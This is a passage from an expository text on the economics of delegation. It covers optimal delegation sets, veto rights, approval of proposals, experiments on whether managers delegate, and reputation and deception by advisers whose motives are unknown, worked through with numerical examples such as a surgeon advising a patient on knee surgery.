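| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.90 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.80 | 0.029 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.063 | 0.75 | 0.042 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.123 | 0.65 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.083 |

The cap hardly matters when the bias is small. It matters a good deal at b = 0.25, where the surgeon's advice is worthless but letting the surgeon decide under a cap still halves the patient's loss compared with deciding alone. At b = 1/2 the cap falls to 1/2 and binds whatever the condition of the knee, so the patient is in effect deciding alone again.

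This solution goes back to Holmström, and to Melumad and Shibano (1991). In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) credit Melumad and Shibano with showing that no other mechanism does better for the principal than the best delegation set. They also cite later proofs that the principal in Holmström's example gains nothing by adding lotteries. So if the patient can commit, knows b and considers every state equally likely, a simple upper limit is the best she can do without paying the surgeon for results.

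### When the middle should be off limits

An upper limit leaves the surgeon a single interval to choose from. Alonso and Matouschek found that a single interval is the best delegation set when the expert's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. Their conditions for this depend on how common the different states are and how the expert's ideal decision changes with the state.

Take a constant bias first, and suppose the patient forbids a narrow band of actions in the middle of the scale. A surgeon who wanted something in the lower half of the band now moves down to its edge, which is closer to what she wants. One who wanted something in the upper half moves up, which is further away. If both cases are equally common, she loses on balance, because squared losses punish the large misses more than they reward the small ones. She gains only if the milder knees are considerably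 more common. If f(θ) is the probability density of the state, a narrow band changes her loss in proportion to

f(θ) + b f′(θ)

A single interval is therefore best if this is never negative. With b = 0.1, the density can fall as the knees get worse, but by no more than a factor of about 2.7 for each step of 0.1. The uniform density doesn't fall at all, so it meets the condition.

The interval can also fail because the expert responds too little to the facts. A surgeon who likes medium-sized operations might want one of size 0.4 + 0.2θ, which is 0.4 for a healthy knee and 0.6 for the worst one. If the patient gives him full discretion, her loss is 0.053. If she permits only 0.25 and 0.75, he picks 0.25 for every knee below 0.5 and 0.75 for every knee above it. Her loss drops to 0.021 because his choice now depends more on the knee.

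The best set of permitted actions also depends on the number of possible states. If a knee can only be healthy or in need of the most extensive operation, a patient who permits only no surgery (0) or that operation (1) gets what she wants from any surgeon with a bias up to 1/2. Given full discretion, the same surgeon would do some unnecessary surgery on the healthy knee. Anesi and Seidmann found that with any finite number of equally likely, evenly spaced states, the best set has gaps between the permitted actions, unless the bias is so large that only one action remains. As the number of states grows, the set converges to Holmström's interval.

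Their example is a jury too eager to avoid deadlock. If the evidence leaves murder in doubt but rules out manslaughter, the jurors may be tempted to convict of manslaughter as a compromise. The judge instructs them to convict on a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence. This prevents the compromise, so they acquit unless the evidence proves him guilty of a particular charge.

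### When she cannot say how common each state is

All these limits depend on the principal's beliefs about the state. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies what she should do if she has none. In its example, a company enters a new market and leaves the investment decision to a local manager who favors expansion for its own sake. Headquarters knows the range of possible market conditions but not how likely each one is, so it judges each rule by its expected loss in the worst state.

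Fixed limits don't help by this standard. If the expert's choice varies with the state at all, then in some state she loses at least b², because he either gets exactly what he wants or picks something even worse for her. The cap of 0.9 lowers the knee patient's average loss, but her worst-case loss is still 0.01. The alternative is to fix one action in advance. The safest is 1/2, where her loss can reach 1/4. The lowest worst-case loss under a fixed rule is therefore the smaller of b² and 1/4. She can get it by giving the expert full discretion when b is at most 1/2 and none when b is larger.

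She can do better by choosing the expert's limits at random. With b = 1/2, her worst-case loss is 1/4 at both extremes. A lottery proposed by He and colleagues permits only the action 1/4 with probability 1/3, and any action from 1/2 to 1 with probability 2/3. In state 0, the expert takes 1/4 or 1/2, and her expected loss is (1/3)(1/16) + (2/3)(1/4) = 3/16. In state 1, he takes 1/4 or 1, and her expected loss is (1/3)(9/16) + 0, which is also 3/16. No other state gives a higher expected loss, so her worst case falls from 1/4 to 3/16. The lottery helps because the fixed action limits her loss when the state is low and the range limits it when the state is high.

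The best rule of this type always permits a low default action, always forbids a band just above it, and sometimes also permits an interval beyond the band, with a floor and a ceiling drawn at random. The default is

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b))

and the worst-case loss is a₀². In state 0 the expert wants b, a little more than the default. To keep him at the default, the principal has to forbid every action closer to b than a₀ is, which means everything between a₀ and 2b − a₀. As the state rises, so does his ideal, and at some point he prefers the floor of the interval to the default.

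The lottery also restrains exaggeration. With squared losses, both parties dislike uncertainty about the action. Under the best rule, choices that raise the average action also make it less predictable, so an expert who overstates the state faces more risk. The principal bears this risk too, which limits how far she can use it.

How much she gains depends heavily on the bias. With b = 1/2, the default is about 0.408 and the worst-case loss about 0.166, a third less than 1/4. With b = 0.1, the exponential term is e⁻⁹, or about 0.00012. The default is then 0.09999, the forbidden band is about 0.00001 wide, and the worst-case loss is 0.009999 instead of 0.01, so a patient with a mildly biased surgeon would lose almost nothing by skipping the lottery. The gain is so small because the rule can hold the average action b/2 below the expert's ideal in state 1 − b, but that distance shrinks by a factor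 of e each time the state falls by b. At b = 0.1 there are nine such steps between state 0.9 and state 0, so hardly any of the distance remains.

He et al. prove that the rule remains optimal if the principal knows only an upper limit on the expert's bias and uses that limit as b. They also show that she can run it as an approval procedure, in which she announces the floor, the expert either keeps the default or applies for more, and a lottery decides whether he gets it. They compare this to companies that release large budgets only to projects that have passed a hurdle. But companies rarely decide by lot, and headquarters would have to accept the draw even when it turned down a plainly good project. The result also depends on the principal's total ignorance of the state. If she knows the average state, other work they cite finds that the best rule is again an interval, sometimes with random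 ends.

### Do people delegate when they should?

Dessein's comparison assumes that the expert's bias is known and does not depend on the expert's private information. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, dropped this assumption in an experiment with 466 participants at the University of Amsterdam. A manager had to choose project A, B or C, and only the worker knew which of four states applied. In three of the states, both wanted the same project, which was A in one state, B in another and C in the third. In the fourth, the conflict state, projects A, B and C earned the manager 120, 80 and 10 points and the worker 10, 80 and 120. The probability that their interests agreed was 0.75, 0.6 or 0.4, depending on the session.

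Participants played 20 rounds in which the worker sent a message and the manager decided, and 20 in which the worker decided but the manager could first strike projects off the list. In each round after that, managers chose between the two arrangements.

| Chance that interests agree | Best permitted set in theory | Managers permitting three, two, one projects | Delegated when free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
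| 0.75 | A, B and C | 66%, 29%, 5% | 37% |
| 0.6 | A and B | 14%, 64%, 23% | 35% |
| 0.4 | A only | 13%, 45%, 42% | 29% |

Managers who had to delegate set limits much as the theory recommends, though at 0.4 more than half gave workers too much freedom. They had reason to be careful, since workers with full discretion took project C in roughly 75 to 87% of conflict cases. Workers rarely punished managers for restricting them, unlike people in an earlier experiment by Falk and Kosfeld. When both parties wanted C but workers could choose only A or B, workers could have spited the manager by taking A, but they did so in at most 10% of cases.

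When managers could choose, they kept the decision about two times in three. Whether that is too often depends on how one expects the worker to talk. At 0.75, a manager who delegates fully earns 72.5 points a round on average. If she keeps the decision and listens to the worker, she earns 67.5 in the best equilibrium without randomising, so she should delegate if she expects that equilibrium. In another equilibrium, the worker in the conflict state sometimes recommends B and sometimes C, and the manager does not always follow a recommendation of C. She then earns about 74, so she should keep the decision. Workers did switch between B and C in the conflict state, though not in the predicted proportions, and they were almost always truthful when interests agreed.

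The managers' earnings show little sign of a costly mistake. In the rounds where they could not choose the arrangement, they earned significantly more with talk than with delegation at 0.6, and there was no significant difference at 0.75 or 0.4. In some later rounds, managers could only keep the decision or give it away without limits, and they gave it away in 15% of cases at 0.6 and 6% at 0.4. That is close to optimal in theory, because at those levels even a manager who always picks A without listening earns more than one who gives the decision away.

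Dominguez Martinez and Sloof (2016), in *Communication versus (Restricted) Delegation*, reported an earlier version of this experiment with two levels of alignment, so the two papers are not independent tests. Dominguez Martinez and Sloof also describe clearer evidence of reluctance to delegate, from an experiment by Lai and Lim (2012). In one of its games, the worker always had a reason to claim that interests agreed, so talk should have been uninformative and the manager should have delegated. Many managers still kept the decision. Lai and Lim attribute this to managers expecting workers to be less than fully strategic and to let slip something useful. That expectation had some basis, given how much senders reveal in Cai and Wang's experiment.

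### Wanting to keep control

People may also hold on to decisions because they like making them. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) studied a setting in which the subordinate must make an effort to become informed, and has less reason to do so if the boss keeps the final decision. Participants tended to keep authority even when delegating would have earned them more. That could reflect mistakes or dislike of risk, so Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) found the point at which each person was indifferent between deciding and delegating, then had the same people value the two resulting gambles when no decision rights were involved. Most had accepted a worse gamble to keep the decision.

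The patient in the knee example may also get a fixed benefit from making the decision herself. At b = 0.1, her expected loss is about 0.022 higher if she listens to the surgeon and then decides than if she gives him discretion up to 0.9. If the benefit of deciding is larger than that, she is right to keep the decision, and an observer who counts only the medical result will wrongly conclude that she has misjudged the surgeon.

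In the Amsterdam experiment, however, Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof found no significant correlation between managers' stated attitudes to control, power and authority and how often the managers delegated. Experience was a better predictor. Managers who had earned more under delegation than under talk in the earlier rounds delegated more often later, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.60.

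## Approving or rejecting what the expert proposes

Many principals wait for the expert's proposal and then approve or reject it, rather than making the decision themselves or handing it over. A patient can refuse the operation her surgeon recommends, but she can't order a different one. Shareholders vote on a merger that the board has negotiated, and a person who reviews an AI system's plan can often only approve or reject it. The *default* is the action that follows if the principal rejects the proposal. A *veto right* lets her choose the default over the proposal, but not make a proposal of her own.

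### Who decides in fact

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In their model, a principal and an agent can carry out one of several projects, which look alike until someone investigates them. She finds out what they are worth with probability E and he does with probability e. If she knows, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only he knows, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. She may be unable to tell whether she would have chosen it, but it is better than nothing on average, and a blind pick of her own could be disastrous. So she approves it. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she expects

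EB + (1 − E)eαB

If E is 0.1 and e is 0.9, she has formal authority over every decision but makes only 10% of them. He effectively makes 81%, and in the other 9% neither knows enough to act. She approves his proposals because that is her best choice each time, not because she is careless. Aghion and Tirole expect principals to lose real authority when they have too much to oversee or too little time. They point out that company directors and outside thesis examiners who wait for the documents before getting involved usually have to accept what they are given.

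More scrutiny can leave her worse off, because the agent has less reason to investigate when she might overrule him. Suppose α is 0.6 and his effort responds to hers so that e = 1 − E. If she never investigates, she expects 0.6B. If she has a 20% chance of finding out the answer, she expects 0.2B + 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6B = 0.584B, which is less even before accounting for her own effort. She gains only if her chance of finding out is above one third. This applies only to an agent who must work to become informed, since one who already knows the answer has no effort to cut back.

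A principal's right to overrule her agent can also make him less forthcoming. An agent who has information that would make her investigation easier will keep it to himself if he expects to lose more from being overruled than he gains when she finds a good project that he missed. An agent with formal authority can share the information without risking being overruled.

Aghion and Tirole describe one case in which an uninformed principal still has some power. If one of the projects would leave her worse off than doing nothing, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent has ruled that project out. This works only if he can give her evidence that she can verify.

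A principal who never rejects a proposal may still have power. The forum post *rubber stamp errors* distinguishes a powerless rubber stamp, where the agent holds the real power, from a powerful one, where the agent proposes nothing the principal would dislike because she could refuse it. Both kinds of principal approve every proposal, so a high approval rate does not show which kind a principal is.

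### Whether a veto right helps

In the knee example with b = 0.1, the patient loses 0.0100 if she gives the surgeon full discretion. A right to refuse would not necessarily reduce this loss, even though she would use it only when refusing was better, because the surgeon adapts his proposals to it.

Suppose the default is no surgery. When her knee needs 0.05, he would like to do 0.15. If he proposed 0.15 and she inferred what her knee needed, she would refuse, because 0 is closer to 0.05 than 0.15 is. Lubensky and Schmidbauer (2016) worked out the most informative equilibrium in *Equilibrium Informativeness in Veto-Based Delegation*. In that equilibrium, he proposes 0.1 when her knee needs less than 0.1, 0.3 when it needs between 0.1 and 0.2, and his own ideal when it needs more. She approves every proposal, and her expected loss is b² + (2/3)b³, or 0.0107.

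The veto right therefore makes her slightly worse off. The healthiest knees get less surgery than under full discretion, but knees between 0.1 and 0.2 get more. This is because, as with cheap talk, the higher proposal must be drastic enough that he would not want to make it for a milder knee, and a proposal of 0.2 would not be drastic enough.

Lubensky and Schmidbauer describe this as strategic misdiagnosis to prevent rejection. Both the extra treatment and the vaguer diagnosis harm the patient, so a study that measures only the extra treatment will underestimate the harm. In their model, insurance that lowers her cost of treatment helps both parties because it brings her wishes closer to the doctor's, which gives him less reason to misdiagnose.

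If the default is 0.5 instead, her loss in the most informative equilibrium is b² + (4/3)b³, or 0.0113. Cases like this are behind Dessein's finding that a veto right usually hurts. In the uniform setting, full discretion is better whenever b is at most a third of the distance from the default to 1, which is about 0.167 here. But the comparison depends on the equilibrium. Lubensky and Schmidbauer mention a less informative one with the same default, in which the surgeon also proposes 0.9 for every knee above 0.8. Her loss is then exactly 0.0100, the same as under full discretion.

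When the conflict is extreme, the veto limits her loss. She can always reject everything and get the default of 0.5, so her expected loss cannot exceed 1/12, or 0.083. If she gave the expert full discretion with b = 0.35, her expected loss would be 0.123.

Marino's *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication* (2007) reaches the opposite conclusion from Dessein. In Marino's model, the veto is better than delegation for any feasible difference in preferences if it makes the agent drop low-quality projects he would otherwise carry out and such projects are likely enough. Some economists attribute the disagreement to the default, which is low in Marino's model and higher in Dessein's. Lubensky and Schmidbauer argue that the result depends on how common the different states are, and that the veto can be better even with Dessein's default.

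The knee example supports them. With a default of 0.5, the surgeon proposes 0.5 for knees between 0.4 and 0.5, whereas under full discretion he would do up to 0.6. The patient gains from the veto on these knees but loses on somewhat worse ones. If every state is equally likely, only a tenth of knees are in the range where she gains. If more than a quarter were, and the rest were still spread evenly, the veto would be better for her than full discretion.

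### Choosing the default

The principal can also choose the default herself. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) showed that a veto with the right default gives her the same result as the best delegation set. In the knee example, this default is 1 − b, or 0.9. The surgeon proposes his ideal when it is below 0.9 and proposes 0.9 otherwise. When he proposes 0.4, she infers that her knee calls for 0.3. She would prefer 0.3, but she can only choose between 0.4 and 0.9, so she approves. She rejects anything above 0.9. The outcome and her loss of 0.0087 are the same as with the best cap in the previous section.

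With the cap, she had to commit to not correcting his choice. Here she can respond to each proposal as she likes, and only has to commit to the default and to having no other alternative. A second fallback would spoil the arrangement. If she could also impose 0.5, she would do so when he proposed 0.55, because that proposal reveals that 0.45 is right for her knee. He would then start to exaggerate.

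| Arrangement, with b = 0.1 | Her expected loss |
|---|---|
| She listens and chooses any action | 0.031 |
| She approves or rejects, default 0.5 | 0.0113 |
| She approves or rejects, default 0 | 0.0107 |
| He has full discretion | 0.0100 |
| She approves or rejects, default 0.9 | 0.0087 |

In this example, veto rights make only a small difference to her loss. Giving up the power to amend proposals cuts it by more than half, whichever of these defaults applies.

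The best default is also strange in practice, because a patient who refused the surgeon's proposal would get nearly the most extensive operation possible. The smaller the surgeon's bias, the more extreme the default has to be. No hospital would offer this, but other principals have more freedom. Mylovanov cites an American budget law that gave $340 million to a system for registering foreign visitors but held back $160 million until committees of Congress had approved a spending plan, so the default was to spend the other $180 million. His general result also requires that the expert doesn't want too much when the principal's ideal is low and too little when it is high. If a surgeon prefers medium-sized operations for every knee, a veto cannot reproduce every possible delegation set.

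### When the proposal can't be adjusted

A bank's underwriters must either grant or refuse a mortgage, so they cannot correct for the loan officer's bias by granting slightly less. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies this kind of decision, in which the principal must accept or reject a project that is either good or bad.

For example, suppose that 40% of the projects in their model are good. A good project is worth 1 to the principal and 1 + b to the expert, and a bad one is worth −1 to each. The expert sees a noisy signal s between 0 and 1, with density 2s for a good project and 2(1 − s) for a bad one, so a project with a higher signal is more likely to be good. Without advice, the principal would reject everything and get 0. If she saw the expert's signal, she would accept projects with signals above 0.6, and her expected payoff would be 0.16.

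With b = 1, the expert wants to go ahead whenever his signal is above about 0.43. She expects a payoff of 0.13 whether she lets him decide or decides herself after hearing his recommendation. The payoffs are the same because she always follows his recommendation. The projects he recommends are good 62.5% of the time, so she accepts them all, and she has no reason to accept the ones he advises against.

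As b rises, he recommends weaker and weaker projects. At b = 5, only half of the projects he recommends are good, and she gains nothing by accepting them. Her right to decide makes no difference until b passes this point. Above it, she rejects everything and avoids the loss she would take if he had the power to decide. A bias can be fairly large and still count as "small" by this standard, since at b = 5 he gains six times as much from a good project as she does.

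The result changes if she also sees a signal of her own, independent of his and just as accurate. Using only her signal, she would expect a payoff of 0.16. If she also asks for his recommendation, still with b = 1, she rejects the project when her signal is below about 0.47, accepts it when her signal is above about 0.91, and follows his advice in between. She then expects about 0.20, compared with 0.13 if she let him decide.

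However, her screening makes him less careful. His advice affects her decision only when her signal is in the middle range. In this example, a signal in that range is encouraging on balance, so he recommends projects even when his own signal is as low as 0.25. Garfagnini and colleagues found that requiring both parties to vote for a project has a similar effect and is worse for her than asking for his recommendation and deciding herself. In one version of the model, they also show that she would gain by committing in advance to rely less on her own signal, because he would then apply a higher standard.

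The decision-maker can also do better by letting the expert give graded advice. If she decides alone when her signal is strong and lets him decide otherwise, she does exactly as well as when she keeps the decision and hears only a yes or no from him. She does strictly better if she keeps the decision and he can choose among three messages, such as "reject", "probably accept" and "certainly accept".

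### Rejecting good proposals on purpose

Some experts want the same action whatever the facts. If a principal lets such an expert choose from any fixed set of actions, he always picks his favourite and she learns nothing. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) shows that she can still get honest proposals by rejecting some of them at random.

In their example, a policy maker can keep the status quo or adopt a mild or an aggressive new policy. The mild policy suits one of two equally likely states, and the aggressive policy suits the other. A new policy is worth 1 to her if it suits the state and −3 if it doesn't, and the status quo is worth 0. Her adviser knows the state, but in either state he gets 2 from the aggressive policy, 1 from the mild one and 0 from the status quo. Without advice, either new policy would give her (1 − 3)/2 = −1 on average, so she keeps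 the status quo.

Now suppose she commits to approving the mild policy whenever he proposes it and the aggressive one only half the time. Proposing the mild policy gives him 1, and so does proposing the aggressive one, since ½ × 2 = 1. He has nothing to gain by lying, so he may as well propose the suitable policy. She then expects

½ × 1 + ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.75

The adviser is only just willing to be honest. If she approved the aggressive policy 49% of the time, he would strictly prefer to propose the mild policy in both states. The arrangement works only if he is exactly indifferent between proposing the two policies, so she has to know his payoffs. If the aggressive policy were worth 4 to him, she could approve it only a quarter of the time, and her expected payoff would be 0.625.

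She needs to commit in advance to sometimes rejecting the aggressive policy. When he proposes it honestly, she knows it is worth 1 to her and the status quo is worth 0, so she wants to approve it every time. But if he expects her to do that, he will propose it in both states.

In one equilibrium without commitment, the adviser always proposes the aggressive policy when it is suitable, and one time in three when it isn't. An aggressive proposal is then suitable with probability (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/6) = 3/4, so approving it is worth ¾ × 1 − ¼ × 3 = 0 to her. Because she is indifferent, she is willing to approve it half the time, which makes him indifferent between his two proposals. Her expected gain comes only from mild proposals, which are worth 1 to her. He makes one with probability ½ × ⅔ = 1/3, so she expects about 0.33.

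She approves half of the aggressive proposals with or without commitment. Without commitment, she is willing to reject the other half only because he lies often enough to make them a bad bet. With commitment, she rejects proposals she knows are right, which would be hard to defend to anyone who saw only one decision, though a public lottery might hold her to her commitment.

Hu and Lei extend the result to a continuous range of states and actions. No other mechanism without payments does better for the principal than this kind of veto. In their main case, the principal is more likely to reject a more ambitious proposal.

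### Proposals designed to win approval

An expert who fears rejection may propose what looks good to the principal instead of what he thinks is best. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) call this *pandering* in *Pandering to Persuade*. In their model, the expert and the principal rank the possible projects the same way, but the expert ignores the value to her of rejecting them all.

Suppose a surgeon can offer a standard operation worth 6 to the patient or a new one worth 10 to half of all patients and 4 to the rest. He knows which group she belongs to and wants her to have the better operation, but he gains nothing if she chooses physiotherapy. If physiotherapy is worth 5 to her, she will accept either operation. He therefore recommends the better one, and her expected benefit is (10 + 6)/2 = 8.

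If physiotherapy improves and is worth 6.5, she will refuse the standard operation. The surgeon knows this, so he recommends the new operation to everyone. She accepts it because it is worth 7 on average. Half of the patients now get an operation worth 4 when both they and the surgeon would have preferred the standard one. The better alternative to surgery has reduced her expected benefit from 8 to 7. If she could give up her right to refuse, he would choose the better operation and her expected benefit would return to 8.

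The new operation is approved because it would be worth 10 if the expert recommended it only when it was better. It is also the riskier of the two operations, so pandering can lead an expert to recommend the riskier option.

The surgeon in this example knows exactly what the patient will refuse, but the proposer in *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) doesn't know what will be vetoed. He always wants the action to be 1, and a veto leaves it at the default of 0. Only the person with the veto knows her ideal action, v. The proposer may offer her a menu of actions instead of a single one.

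If he cares only about the average action, his best offer depends on how her ideal action, v, is distributed between 0 and 1. Suppose low values are more common, with density 2(1 − v). If he offers only 1, she accepts when v is above ½, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average action is 0.25. If he lets her choose anything between 0 and 1, she picks v, and the average is 0.33. With the opposite density, 2v, offering only 1 yields an average of 0.75 and the full menu yields 0.67, so he makes no concession.

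A reviewer can thus gain from keeping her limits private if the proposer thinks a veto is likely. Kartik and colleagues also found that the proposer offers her less choice when he expects her wishes to be closer to his. But she has to be able to judge the options he offers, and the patient in the knee example cannot do that.

### Setting a standard for proposals

A company that hires a search firm can judge each candidate it meets, but it never sees the ones the firm left out. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) study this problem in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*. The agent examines several options and proposes one, and the principal can commit beforehand to a rule for which proposals she will accept. They show that a simple threshold rule can guarantee her at least half of what she would expect if she examined all the options herself and took the best. The guarantee holds however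 much the agent's tastes differ from hers, as long as he prefers an accepted proposal to none.

The proof adapts an argument about when to stop searching. Let the options be independent, and set the threshold τ so that the chance that at least one option reaches it is exactly one half. If any option does, the principal gets at least τ. If exactly one does, the agent must propose that one, so she also gets the whole of its excess over τ. For any option that reaches τ, the chance that no other does is at least one half. She therefore expects at least

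½τ + ½ × (the sum of the options' expected excesses over τ)

The best option is worth at most τ plus the sum of all the excesses, so this is at least half of the best option's expected value.

A threshold can't always get her much more than half of what she would get by choosing the best option every time. Suppose one option is always worth 1, and another is worth 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. Choosing the better one each time would give her 0.99 + 1 = 1.99 on average. If her threshold is 1 or less, an agent who likes the first option always proposes it, and she gets 1. If her threshold is higher, she gets 100 one time in a hundred, which is also 1 on average.

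Ordinary cases can be much better. With ten options whose values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the best is worth 0.91 on average. If the principal accepts only options worth at least 0.787, there is a 9% chance that none qualifies. She therefore expects at least 0.71, even if the agent always proposes the worst option that passes.

The threshold works only if the patient commits to it, because she must turn down an option worth 0.7 even though it is better than nothing. She must also be able to tell what an option is worth once she sees it, unless she can pay someone to inspect it. If she cannot tell whether an operation is worth 0.3 or 0.8 to her, she cannot apply the threshold, and the surgeon can present any operation as meeting it.

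## When the expert's motives are unknown

So far we have assumed that the patient knows exactly how much more surgery the surgeon wants than she does. Usually she would have to guess, since she may never find out whether he earns a fee for each operation or a fixed salary. His recommendation then changes what she believes about him as well as her knee, and he knows she will remember it the next time he advises her.

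### Honest until the stakes are high

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. That person can show he is reliable only through his actions, so he becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. The paper also describes when he gains by exploiting the reputation he has built.

Intelligence services face this problem with their informers, as Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) discuss. Suppose an intelligence chief will hear from the same informer twice. Each time, a convoy is equally likely to take the north road or the south road, and she decides how to divide her patrols between them. If she posts a share a of her patrols on the road the convoy takes, she loses (1 − a)² times the stakes, which are 1 the first time and 10 the second. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the informer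 is a friend, who always tells the truth. Otherwise he is an enemy, who gains whatever she loses. After each convoy, she learns which road it took.

The enemy has no reputation to protect the second time, so he lies. Because she knows he might, she posts 80% of her patrols on the road he names. Only 20% are then in the right place, and he gains 10 × 0.8² = 6.4. If she knew he was an enemy, she would ignore him and divide her patrols equally, and he would gain only 10 × 0.5² = 2.5.

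Suppose she expects both friends and enemies to tell the truth in the first report, so she follows it completely. An enemy who lies gains 1 immediately and 2.5 later, a total of 3.5. If he tells the truth, he gains nothing at first but 6.4 later. He therefore tells the truth about the small convoy and lies about the large one.

His accurate first report is no evidence of his loyalty, because an enemy would have made the same report, so she should still put the chance that he is a friend at 80%. Her expected loss is then 1.6 over the two convoys, compared with 2.75 if she had no informer, so she is right to use him. If she took his good record as proof of friendship and posted all her patrols where he said, her expected loss would be 2.0.

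If the stakes were equal, an enemy would be much more tempted to lie the first time. In equilibrium he would lie about 83% of the time, so an accurate first report would raise her trust from 80% to about 96%. A first task reveals something about his motives only if an enemy would be tempted to fail it. If her initial trust is 80%, an enemy will always report accurately the first time when the second convoy matters at least about 2.6 times as much as the first. If her initial trust is 60%, the second convoy has to matter about nine times as much, because he has less to gain from a reputation that is only moderately good.

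Starting small can still be the best approach in the reverse case, where the adviser's motives are known and the decision-maker's are not. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that when the possible conflict is large, the best equilibrium for both has stakes that begin small and grow. The stakes grow at a rate that keeps a biased decision-maker indifferent, in every period, between behaving well and revealing her bias. Because she sometimes reveals it early, good behaviour gradually builds the adviser's trust.

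Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, tested whether people anticipate such a betrayal. Participants received messages for twenty periods, one of which counted for much more than the rest. The sender was either a person who gained when the participant chose wrongly or a machine that always told the truth, and after each period participants learned whether the sender had lied. According to the published version (2021), roughly a quarter of the time hostile senders told the truth until the key period and then lied, and this paid better than any other strategy observed. Most receivers who had not yet caught a lie were no more cautious in the key period than before. Ettinger and Jehiel can explain the results by assuming that three quarters of the participants reasoned coarsely, meaning roughly that they judged a sender by his average honesty and did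 not consider how it might change with the stakes.

In Sobel's model, the intelligence chief learns for certain when the informer has lied. Bénabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, extended the model to experts who can be honestly mistaken, such as market commentators, and found that a manipulator can then deceive people repeatedly without ever being fully found out. Suppose a friend is right 90% of the time and an enemy always reports the opposite of what he believes. After one wrong report, the chief's trust falls from 80% to about 31%, not to zero. It falls less if the enemy lies less often.

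*The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2020) found that reputation also had a limited effect in a laboratory market. Investors could detect some of the experts' lies afterwards, but others remained deniable. When experts could build a reputation, they told fewer detectable lies but just as many deniable ones.

### Good advice that looks bad

Sobel's friend is always honest, but Morris (2001) found in *Political Correctness* that a friend who also worries about his reputation may hide the truth to protect it. In Morris's leading example, a social scientist who is not racist concludes that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If he says so, the policy maker will think it more likely that he is racist and will discount his advice on other subjects. He may therefore recommend affirmative action against his judgement. If the policy maker expects this, she has no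 reason to believe him even when he recommends it sincerely.

Morris assumes that the adviser cares only about current and future decisions, not about being well thought of for its own sake. A good adviser wants exactly what the decision-maker wants. A bad adviser always wants the same decision, whatever the facts, and everyone knows which decision that is.

An investor takes advice on two investments, one after the other. Each is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser's information about it is right 75% of the time. In each, she invests a share of her budget equal to the probability that it will do well, given what she has heard. There is a 50% chance that the adviser is good. A bad adviser wants her to buy as much as possible, perhaps because he has surplus stock to sell. If he cares equally about the two decisions, he says "buy" both times. Suppose for now that a good adviser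 reports his information truthfully. Her belief that the adviser is good then changes as follows.

| First recommendation and result | Belief that he is good, starting from 0.50 |
|---|---|
| "Don't buy", whatever happens | 1.00 |
| "Buy", and the investment does well | 0.43 |
| "Buy", and the investment does badly | 0.20 |

A good adviser who says "buy" loses some of his reputation even if he turns out to be right, and he would be trusted more if he had said "don't buy" and been wrong.

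When his information is favourable, he therefore has to weigh the first decision against the second. She invests 58% of the first budget if he says "buy" and 25% if he says "don't buy". Honesty lowers her expected squared loss on the first decision by about 0.222. But it also makes her trust him less the second time, which raises her expected loss on that decision by about 0.019. He stays honest as long as the second decision is less than about twelve times as important as the first.

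If the second decision is important enough, the good adviser sometimes says "don't buy" when he should say "buy". Saying "buy" then hurts an adviser's reputation even more. The investor also gives "don't buy" less weight, because she knows that good advisers sometimes say it insincerely, so saying it insincerely does less harm to the current decision. Morris proves that if the second decision is even more important, good advisers' attempts to distinguish themselves from bad ones leave the first recommendation with no information at all. This happens only when the first decision is relatively unimportant.

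The investor can still gain from keeping track of her adviser. A bad adviser may sometimes give honest advice to protect his reputation, and what she learns about him improves her second decision. Morris calls these the discipline effect and the sorting effect, and shows that either can be larger or smaller than the harm from good advisers who hold back. When the harm is larger, she would do better if someone else with the same interests, who had not seen the first recommendation, made the second decision.

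The problem arises only when a bad adviser is known to lean one way. In Sobel's model, the enemy wants the opposite of whatever is right, so no particular true statement makes a friend look like an enemy, and the friend has no reason to avoid one. The problem also disappears if the adviser can later prove what he knew. If his information is perfect and he cares enough about the second decision, there is an equilibrium in which he tells the truth, because the decision-maker can treat any wrong report as proof that he is bad. Morris's result therefore applies mostly to expert judgement that is fallible and hard to document.

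### Disclosing conflicts of interest

Disclosure rules aim to reduce uncertainty about experts' motives. Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2008), in *Clearly Biased Experts*, list American laws that require investment advisers, lobbyists and political advertisers to disclose their interests, but also cite models in which disclosure backfires. Morgan and Stocken (2003), who studied stock analysts, and Dimitrakas and Sarafidis (2005) found that revealing an expert's bias can hurt communication when people are unsure how large the bias is. Li and Madarász (2008) found that it always hurts communication when people are unsure of the bias's direction. According to *To Disclose or Not to Disclose*, disclosing an uncertain bias never benefits either the decision-maker or the expert.

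In the knee example, suppose the surgeon either earns a fee per operation and wants 0.25 more surgery than the patient does, or works for an insurer that rewards restraint and wants 0.25 less. The patient considers the two equally likely. If the surgeon discloses which bias he has, his advice is worthless, as with any known bias of 0.25, and she expects to lose 0.083.

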